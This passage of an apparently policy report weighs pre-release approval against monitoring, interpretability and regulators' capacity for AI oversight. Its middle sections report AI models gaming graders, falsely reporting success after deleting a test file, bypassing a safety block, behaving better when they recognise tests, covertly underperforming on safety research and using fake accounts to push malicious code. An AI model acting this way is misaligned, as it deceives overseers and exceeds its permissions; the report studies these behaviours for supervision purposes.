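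Even thorough trials miss many safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new medicines after approval. The FDA later issued a serious new warning or safety notice for 71 of them (32%), counting three that manufacturers withdrew. Very few of the problems that approval missed were bad enough to take the medicine off the market.

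Both kinds of check failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, although important officials did not fully understand flight-control software that could push its nose down. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. The FAA then calculated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. Better data would not have helped much, because the FAA already had a clear warning and did not ground the aircraft.

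Zandermann therefore overstates the contrast in suggesting that older industries could rely on fixed standards and a finished design. Approval also probably does not require a complete understanding of the product, since regulators approve medicines based on trial results even when researchers only partly know how they work. But Zandermann is right about how quickly products change. A medicine approved ten years ago still contains the same active ingredient, while a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Accidents are also easier to recognise in aviation than in AI, because a plane crash is obvious, whereas a wrongly rejected loan applicant looks just like a correctly rejected one.

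### How long a check stays valid

A check can lose its value when the provider updates the model, someone gives it new tools, or the world changes while the model stays the same.

The evidence is strongest for fixed models. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, trained seven kinds of model on admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that treated everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily, and a test of the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

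A fixed model can also go wrong within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The remaining patients were probably sicker, so some of these alerts may have been correct. The study therefore measures the extra burden on staff better than the loss of accuracy.

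*Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022) examined the problem more broadly, using four common types of model trained on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. It found that quality declined over time in 91% of cases, though that figure doesn't measure how much the models declined. Some got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

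Updates change the model itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether two versions of GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. The March 2023 version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%, about as well as guessing. Critics replied that the newer version had not necessarily lost an ability and might just have responded differently to the same prompt. That distinction would hardly matter to a company whose product relied on the old behaviour. Both versions had the same product name, so a certificate for "GPT-4" would have covered two systems with very different results.

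New tools can change what a model can do without changing the model itself. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on real software faults. The model fixed 1.3% of them when the researchers only gave it files that seemed relevant, and 12.5% when it could search, edit and run the code through a purpose-built interface. Current models do far better on such tasks, but the comparison is still useful because an evaluator who tested GPT-4 Turbo without tools would have missed about nine-tenths of the faults it could fix.

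No single expiry date would suit all these cases. Audits every six months would have caught the changes in the sepsis alerts and GPT-4 late, and a user can add tools at any time. An authority could retest systems on a regular schedule, and sooner after events such as an update, a new tool or a sudden shift in results.

### Monitoring against the original test

Zandermann cites Dolin and colleagues against one-time certification, but the monitoring they argue for depends on a test before release. Under their test for lost performance, if a diagnostic model was initially right in 90% of cases and the hospital tolerates a fall of 5 percentage points, the alarm should sound once there is good statistical evidence that accuracy has dropped below 85%. Without a reliable starting figure, the hospital would not know how much accuracy the model had lost.

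The paper also describes a test against a fixed minimum. If the hospital requires at least 80%, a model with a true accuracy of 84% still meets the minimum, even though it has lost more than the hospital tolerates. An authority would have to decide in advance which test matters. It should also compare each new score with the original, because a model that lost 2 points every quarter would never fall by 5 points from one quarter to the next.

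The smaller the fall, the more evidence the hospital needs. If it measured 80%, it would need about 270 correctly diagnosed cases from before release and the same number afterwards to conclude, at the 5% level, that the fall exceeded 5 points. If it measured 84%, it would need about 6,000 from each period. Where correct diagnoses are missing, Dolin and colleagues consider substitutes, such as billing codes or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These can save time, but they introduce errors and may themselves drift.

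The researchers also discuss letting a medical model keep learning from new patients. Such a model could adapt quickly, but regulators need versions they can reproduce, and a model that updates itself can follow random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. These concerns favour releasing a fixed version, monitoring it and replacing it deliberately, which is close to the case for approval.

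Their best-known figure, that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan, comes from Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which examined public approval documents for 692 devices. A manufacturer may monitor a device without including a plan in those documents, so the figure may understate how many devices are monitored. The same review found detailed results of performance studies for only 46% of the devices, so the public record of testing before release is also incomplete. The paper by Dolin and colleagues argues for a method and does not measure how fast medical AI drifts, so it supports Zandermann's sentence less well than the studies of kidney injury and sepsis would have.

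### When the law requires a new check

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

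A company other than the provider can also make a substantial modification. For example, if an employer connects its hiring software to a tool that searches applicants' social media accounts, and this affects compliance, the employer legally becomes the provider and must have the modified system assessed. General-purpose models have a different threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Adding tools requires no training, so it would not reach this threshold, no matter how much it expanded what the model could do.

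American law lets the makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. A version that passed could go to hospitals without a new review, but the manufacturer would need one if it wanted the software to detect a different disease.

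These plans suit systems that change often, because the authority approves a procedure instead of a single version. The EU's rule has a similar purpose but provides less outside control. A company that assesses its own recruitment software decides which future changes its assessment covers, without needing an official's prior agreement.

Neither set of rules requires a new approval when the world changes but the model stays the same, the case with the strongest evidence of drift. In the EU, a certificate from a notified body expires after at most five years for AI in Annex I products and four for Annex III systems. The Act sets no expiry date for a provider's assessment of its own system. A recruitment tool could therefore rely on the same assessment for ten years if nobody changed it substantially, and only the provider's monitoring or an official inspection would show whether the results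 were still sound. Legislators could fix this without adopting continuous observation by giving self-assessments an expiry date too.

### Harms that each approach catches and misses

| Harm | Approval before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| A common fault that exists from the start | Usually catches it before anyone suffers | Catches it after people have suffered |
| A rare fault | Often misses it | Can catch it once many people use the system |
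| Misuse of a model whose copies have spread | Can prevent the release | Records the misuse but cannot recall the copies |
| Drift in an unchanged system | Misses it | Catches it if someone learns the correct outcomes |
| New abilities from added tools | Misses them unless testers tried similar tools | Catches them if the monitoring covers the tools |
| A model that behaves better under test | May miss it | Has a better chance, unless the model also detects the monitoring |
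| An escape during development | Misses it unless approval also covers training and internal use | Misses it if monitoring starts at release |
| Discrimination that nobody measures | Misses it | Misses it |

Requiring approval can also do harm by keeping out systems that would have helped. If the emergency-call software made one dangerous error in 1,000 calls but human operators made three, refusing it would lead to more deaths. Testers should compare a system with whatever it would replace, as well as with an ideal. Incident reports can identify people harmed by a bad release, but no database records the people a rejected system would have saved. An agency that expects blame only for its approvals therefore has a reason to refuse too often.

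## Whether supervisors need to understand a model's internals

Tests before release and monitoring afterwards both judge a model by what it does. These methods can fail if the model behaves well only when it seems to be under observation, so some researchers also want to examine the calculations inside it. In the UNESCO volume, Kevin Zandermann advises authorities not to base supervision on such examinations, calling total transparency "an impossible standard that has the potential to paralyse regulatory action". Zandermann says officials should instead interpret a system's behaviour in its legal and social context.

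That advice is good for a credit model but weaker for the most capable general-purpose models, because at least one leading developer now uses evidence from inside its models when assessing them before release.

### How researchers look inside a model

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives and the weights the network learned in training. A developer can read all these numbers, but a large model has billions of them and nobody decided what they should mean.

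Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which neurons and connections in a model do what. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes an early success with image recognition, where researchers found a neuron that detected cars partly by responding to active wheel detectors below. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas, which allows a model to store more concepts than it has neurons.

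The dispute is mainly about three tools:

- A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, mention software that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures, a fault that such a map makes obvious.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
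- A linear probe is a simple classifier. Researchers record a model's activations on examples they have already labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and find the weighted sum that best separates the two.

Even a correct saliency map can be ambiguous. It might highlight a person's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult" without showing whether the model responded to their colour or to the smile. Sparse autoencoders may miss most of a model's concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the company had found about 3% at most.

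### The evidence against decoding models

Zandermann relies mainly on *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, which argues that more than a decade of interpretability work has produced almost nothing of practical use. For example, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons involved in a single task in a model called Chinchilla, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a model of several terabytes into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

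The evidence on saliency maps comes from a test in which researchers took a trained network, replaced some of its layers with random values and drew the map again. The map barely changed, so it could not have shown what the network had learned. The essay's example uses only one technique, guided backpropagation, but Zandermann's summary extends the result to saliency maps in general. An authority could use the same test. If a lender offers a saliency map to justify refusing a loan, officials could ask for a second map from a copy of the model with some layers randomized.

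In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). They then tried the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not sort even the training examples properly. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts, and further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being but kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped find flaws in the data, such as prompts in one group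 that tended to end in brackets.

This result supports Zandermann's doubts about one method, but it doesn't show that authorities should ignore a model's internals. Linear probes, which performed better, also use internal activations. Smith and colleagues expect probes to be a useful, low-compute way to monitor advanced models.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the test itself in an online exchange. Marks argued that even a perfect set of features might not beat an ordinary probe at sorting prompts, and that using a probe only for sorting doesn't count as interpretability, because nobody learns how the model works. Whether a supervisor needs to know how the model works depends on the task. An alarm can be useful without an explanation, but a supervisor who orders a product withdrawn needs to give reasons that a court can review.

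Other research has found similar weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A tool can therefore seem to fit a model well while missing most of its features.

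Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but much better at discovering ones nobody thought to look for. This would reconcile the good and bad results. If they are right, an authority that suspects sex discrimination should test for it directly. The features a sparse autoencoder finds might help when the authority does not know what to suspect.

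Hendrycks and Hiscott also support some study of internals. They have their own method to promote, a "top-down" approach called representation engineering that looks for patterns across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Zandermann borrows their comparison with meteorologists, who do not predict storms by tracking molecules, but does not mention the top-down approach. Meteorologists do measure temperature and pressure throughout the atmosphere, which is closer to that approach than to observing only a model's outputs.

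### Five qualities of a useful explanation

Zandermann's positive proposal draws on five qualities from the XAI 2.0 manifesto by Longo and colleagues, published in a journal in 2024. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, the wider field of making AI decisions understandable to people. The earlier example of a loan model that came to approve 60% of one group and 43% of another shows what each quality would mean for an official.

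| Quality | Meaning | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Context-based | Uses categories that people recognise | "It marks down short employment records", not "input 212 scored −0.7" |
| Falsifiable | Makes a prediction that someone can test | "With two more years in the same job, this applicant would have got the loan" |
| Actionable | Helps someone decide what to do | Shows which change to the model would narrow the gap |
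| Interdisciplinary | Combines several kinds of expertise | A lawyer and a credit analyst judge whether short employment is a fair criterion |
| Multi-faceted | Covers why, what if and what should be, as well as how | Explains why the lender uses the criterion and whom it harms |

Falsifiability is the most useful of these to an authority because it lets officials check an explanation without examining the model's internals. Suppose the lender claims that its model refused 100 applicants because they had been employed too briefly. Officials could resubmit those applications with a longer employment record and nothing else changed. If the model now approves 90 of them, the explanation is largely right for these applicants. If it approves only 15, the lender has probably misunderstood its own model or is hiding something.

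The manifesto turns away from internals less than Zandermann suggests. Its keywords include "concept-based" explanations, which Zandermann gives as "context-based", and researchers can look for such concepts in a model's activations. Longo and colleagues also mention linking concepts to specific neurons. They present their work as a list of open problems, 27 in the 2023 version and 28 by Zandermann's count of the published one, so the five qualities are goals for research. The manifesto does not show that authorities which adopt them make better decisions.

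It also points to decision trees as a way around the problem in finance. Lenders often have to give a rejected applicant a clear reason, and some use these models, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. A person can read a small tree directly. Some of the researchers Longo and colleagues cite say that opaque models are only marginally more accurate. Where that is true, a supervisor could reasonably ask why the lender needs one.

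### Amodei's case for an "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of the opposing view, and Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote partly in reply to it. Amodei compares a generative model to a plant, because developers set the conditions for its growth but do not design its structure. They therefore cannot rule out that training has given it a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testing its behaviour is of limited help, because a deceptive model would try to pass. Amodei compares relying on such tests to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

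Amodei wants a scan that would reveal such problems with high probability, and in April 2025 he expected one within five to ten years. Part of his evidence was an exercise at Anthropic in which one team secretly planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Marks, who worked on the exercise, noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good method. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interpretability, since Amodei hoped to sell it to industries that must explain their decisions.

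Amodei and Zandermann are closer than they appear on whether the law should require such scans. Amodei opposed making them compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law could require. His essay instead recommended that governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. It also recommended that governments restrict chip exports to China to give the research more time. Zandermann wants authorities to plan without interpretability. The two disagree about whether society can safely do without it once models become much more capable.

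### What developers found inside their models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a detailed examination of the internals of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The company used sparse autoencoders, probes and a newer tool, the activation verbaliser, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. It also amplified or weakened particular patterns inside the model to see whether its behaviour changed.

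| Episode | What the model did | What the internal tools added |
|---|---|---|
| It was told not to use macros (small automated scripts) | Used them, and added a variable stating that it had not | Descriptions of a trick to mislead an automated grader, which its written reasoning never mentioned |
| It was told not to modify test files | Deleted one that its own change had broken, and reported success | Signs of concern that a grader might penalise the deletion |
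| It could not complete a task with the tools it had | Found another way to run commands | Features for bypassing security, which flagged the episode for review |
| It faced ethically difficult test scenarios | Answered as if they were real | Signs that it treated some of them as tests |

In the first two cases, an inspector could have identified the misconduct from the code and the missing file. The internal tools mainly suggested why it happened. The reason can matter a great deal, because a careless deletion and a deliberate attempt to deceive call for different remedies. In the third case, the tools helped people find the episode, which is valuable when training produces far more records than anyone can read.

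Researchers also found in the experiments that when they strengthened patterns linked to calm or relaxation, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening patterns linked to frustration had the opposite effect. Observation alone would probably not have suggested these results.

But the tools could mislead. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's descriptions may include invented details. In the case of the deleted file, those descriptions contained repeated signs of reasoning about a grader, while the sparse autoencoder showed none. In another case, features for evasion and secrecy became active as the model worked around a safety block, yet the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Amplifying a feature for risky code sometimes made the model refuse the risky action. An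 official therefore could not treat an active "deception" feature as proof of deception. Much of the work used earlier versions of the model, which behaved worse than the one Anthropic released.

Internal findings need interpretation just as monitoring data do, which is Zandermann's own argument applied to a kind of evidence the paper largely dismisses.

### When a model recognises a test

The most important internal finding for supervisors is evidence that Mythos Preview could often tell a test from real work. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns that it took the situation to be an evaluation. In most of these turns, the model did not say so. The figure was roughly 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from the company's everyday coding work, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

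The company then weakened the patterns linked to this recognition in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly. Changing unrelated patterns had smaller effects or no clear effect. By intervening inside the model, researchers therefore learned that the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

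The more tests a model recognises, the more its results can understate how often it misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of all tests but never in the 43% it recognises, all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 57%, so its rate when it does not suspect a test is 2% ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%. If it recognised 90% of the tests, the same 2% would imply a rate of 20%. This assumes that the tests it recognises are otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful because extreme scenarios are probably easier to spot.

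According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), the 43% figure comes from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2. It is the share of test transcripts in which internal readings connected recognition of a test to a particular choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It cannot be compared with the earlier 7.6%, which counted single turns and used another method. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An authority would need to know both to correct the test results.

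Outsiders can measure some of this from behaviour alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, but an authority could repeat it on other tasks without access to the model's internals. The reverse experiment, convincing a suspicious model that nobody is testing it, is much harder.

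Monitors can also miss poor work. At first, peralice thought an automated grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, but the code did not match that account. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to notice.

### What the incidents added

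Observing a model's behaviour can still reveal more than examining its internals. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that analysis of its internals indicated it registered them as transgressions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, then gave the model a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

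After this and other incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Evidently, a developer who knows that a model registers an action as wrong still cannot tell from that how often the model will take it.

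The same case shows that good behaviour in a test can have more than one explanation. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or better recognition of tests. Only the first would make the models safer in real use. More results from the same exercise could not settle the matter, because both explanations predict good results.

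Recognising tests may so far have little effect on how models behave. Anthropic found in June that the internal representations of another model, Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. This is reassuring about Sonnet 5, but the experiment with Fable 5.2 is a reason not to assume that the effect will be small in the next model.

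### Which questions outcomes can answer

| Question | Are outcomes enough? | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lender approve one group less often? | Yes, with enough applicants | Little |
| Why did the model reject this applicant? | Often, if officials can change the inputs and try again | A check on the lender's explanation |
| Does exam software infer emotions? | Only partly | Signs that it represents emotions and uses them |
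| Does a model behave the same when nobody tests it? | Only if someone can check real use | Signs that it recognises tests, and what happens when researchers suppress them |
| Does a model have a hidden aim? | Perhaps not until it acts on it | A possible warning, but no reliable all-clear |

The gap between 60% and 43% is enough to open a case against the lender, whatever the model contains. Internal evidence could even mislead officials here, because a model with no recognisable concept of ethnic origin can still discriminate through postcodes or employment histories.

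Exam software is a harder case, because the test with actors could show that anxious faces led to more flags from RemoteExam but not that the software inferred emotions. Officials could ask for a probe trained to detect anxiety in the software's activations. A successful probe would show only that the activations contained information about anxiety. If suppressing the pattern the probe found also removed the extra flags, officials would have much better evidence that the software used that information.

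Hidden aims are the hardest case for Zandermann's approach. A model that aims to please its users and one that aims to escape supervision when it gets the chance could give identical answers in every test. Passing 1,000 tests bounds the failure rate only in situations like those tests, and real use is a different situation if the model can tell when it is being tested. Evidence from a model's internals is the most promising way to tell such models apart before one of them acts, but supervisors cannot yet use it to certify that a model has no hidden aim.

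Most national authorities will rarely face that last question, because they supervise products such as recruitment and credit software. It matters more to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. If the Office can get the necessary access, it should be careful about requiring models to reach a set score on internal measurements. A developer that trained its model to reach that score might teach it to avoid detection instead of the behaviour being measured. Anthropic states that it never used feature activations, which are one such measurement, directly as a training signal.

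Nearly all the 2026 evidence about model internals described here comes from one company examining its own models with its own tools. The planted-flaw exercise suggests how an authority could check such tools. An independent team would secretly train a known fault into some copies of a model, and the developer would have to use its tools to identify the faulty copies. If the tools missed half of the planted faults, officials would know that a clean scan of the real model was only weak evidence that it had no faults.

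## Whether authorities have the staff, money and access

The AI Act requires member states to give their supervisory authorities enough money, and enough staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. In its 2021 proposal for the law, the European Commission expected each country to need 1 to 25 full-time officials for this, depending on what it already had. There appears to be no public overview of how many officials countries have hired. Governments must report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, but the first reports, due in August 2025, do not seem to be public. The best available figures are for the EU's own AI Office.

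### Staff and budgets

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Around the end of that year, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. By June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models.

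| Body | Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, total | End of 2024 | About 85 | Voss |
| AI Office, total | June 2026 | More than 140 | Agence Europe |
| AI Office, model safety and evaluation | June to July 2026 | 36 to just over 40 | Stan, Agence Europe |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | End of 2024 | More than 150 | Voss |
| Innovation department of Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) | September 2026 | 43 | Lobato |

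AISI also started with more money than the AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts AISI's initial funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million, though the two sums may not cover the same period. The two bodies also do different work. AISI tests advanced models and does not enforce any law, while the AI Office writes guidance, promotes research and now also has to enforce the law against companies.

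Pay is probably part of the hiring problem, but there appears to be no reliable comparison of what supervisors and AI companies pay for similar work. Transformer found that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, so the Office competes for staff with other governments as well as with industry.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the Act. The investigation also pointed to worries about competitiveness and to the Act's general exemption for testing before release, neither of which more staff would remove.

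Far fewer figures are available for national authorities. ANPD's 43 people run a sandbox with three companies, among other tasks, and the authority planned a total of 20 inspections of AI systems for 2026 and 2027. Gabon, which UNESCO has invited into its network of authorities, does not appear to have published any staff figure for AI supervision. It is also unknown how many high-risk systems European authorities will have to cover, because providers do not yet have to register them.

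### How much a small team could review

Suppose a national authority has five AI specialists, each with 200 working days a year after holidays, illness and training. If complaints, enquiries and meetings with other authorities take 30% of their time, together they have about 700 days a year left for reviews and monitoring.

| Task | Assumed working days | Number possible in a year if the team did nothing else |
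|---|---|---|
| Reading a provider's documentation critically | 15 | 46 |
| Full review, with tests, by a lawyer, a data scientist and a sector expert | 70 | 10 |
| Clearing up a false alarm from monitoring data | 3 | 233 |

In a country with 1,000 high-risk systems, the team would need a century to review them all fully, or 50 years if each review took half as long. A provider that expected only random inspections would have little reason to fear one.

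Continuous monitoring helps only if it produces few false alarms. If the authority tested all 1,000 systems every month at the 5% level, it should expect 600 false alarms a year, even if every system worked properly. Clearing them up would take 1,800 days, more than twice the time the team has. Dividing the 5% risk among the twelve monthly tests, as in the lending example, would cut this to about 50 false alarms and 150 days. The team could manage that, but it would notice some real problems later than it would with the 5% tests.

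A small authority will therefore mostly react to complaints. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report, predicts the same for the EU's central team and advises companies that their main short-term risk is a complaint, not a random audit. Rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, so few will complain about it. An authority would do well to reserve two or three of its ten full reviews for systems nobody has complained about.

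### What authorities may demand to see

Inside the EU, the law gives authorities far more access than they have the staff to use.

| Who may ask | For what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Technical documentation of a high-risk system, and logs the provider controls | A reasoned request |
| Market surveillance authority | The data used to train, validate and test the system, by remote access if appropriate | The authority needs them for its task |
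| Market surveillance authority | Source code | The authority needs it to judge compliance, and documents and tests have not been enough |
| AI Office | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | A request that states its legal basis and purpose |
| AI Office | Access to the model itself, including source code, to evaluate it | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |

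Once the high-risk duties begin, these powers will give an official most of what they need to examine the hiring tool that disadvantages returning parents. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and the national authority cannot get the information it needs, the authority can ask the AI Office for help.

Logs may be deleted before an authority needs them, because providers only have to keep them for a suitable period of at least six months. If an applicant complains eight months after a rejection, the record of how the software scored the application may be gone. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but it describes how the system should work, not how it handled a particular application.

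The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers to do so took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler considers the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. They are backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A small office can send such requests with little effort because the company does most of the work of answering, but checking whether the answers are true requires staff who could have run the tests themselves.

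Outside the EU, access usually depends on the company's consent. AISI tests models that developers agree to share, and the US government's AI centre also works largely through agreements. These agreements can give testers very close access, as AISI's work on Mythos 5 showed. But a developer can narrow or end them, and is most likely to do so when the results are bad.

### What UNESCO's training achieved

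UNESCO's project trained more than 700 civil servants in over 15 member states, an average of at most about 47 per country. The Commission expected no country to need more than 25 full-time officials, so many participants must either handle AI as one of several tasks at existing regulators or work on it outside the supervisory authorities. Werner adds that the project moved from collecting good practices to producing structured training materials and holding national workshops during 2025.

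There is no public evidence that the training changed how any authority works. The 97% approval rate covers only participants who gave feedback, and people can enjoy a course without being able to apply it. Supervisors have also had few chances to use what they learned, because the high-risk duties have not begun. UNESCO could still have tested participants' skills by, for example, giving them the documentation of a fictional system with ten serious gaps before the course and a similar file six months later. If they found three gaps the first time and seven the second, that would be much stronger evidence of improved skills than a satisfaction survey.

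Training also cannot replace staff. If a course made the five specialists in the example above 20% faster, they would complete about 12 full reviews instead of 10.

### Building expertise inside government

The most direct way to address the shortage is to hire more people. Voss wanted more than 200 staff to implement the AI rules. In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise its capacity to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a more modest plan to recruit 53 people for central enforcement and a sandbox.

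Experts employed by a public authority can apply what they learn from examining one company to the next. They do not depend on companies for contracts, and they can judge whether a company's answer to a request for information makes sense. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as warning that AI is outpacing "governments' ability to adapt". An authority with no staff who can test models will learn about new AI abilities from the companies or the news.

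But recruiting on this scale is slow. To grow from 36 to 160 people in four years, a unit needs 124 additional staff. If a fifth of its employees left each year, it would also have to replace nearly 80 people, bringing the total to about 200 hires. Small countries could save effort by pooling specialists. If five authorities each spent 70 working days reviewing the same hiring tool, the work would take 350 days. One shared review, plus five days in each country to apply national law, would take 95 days.

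Experts on a government payroll are not automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House's influence over the American AI centre has raised concerns. The centre, CAISSI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An inspector may soften a draft finding if they expect a minister to read it, just as they might if they hoped to work for the company they were inspecting.

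### Auditors paid by the companies

A second answer is to have private firms do the checking and charge the developers for it. The United States has chosen this for its largest AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

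The companies set dates for these commitments on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

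One purpose of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it in a quote from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls would address the kind of break-in that happened in summer 2026. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

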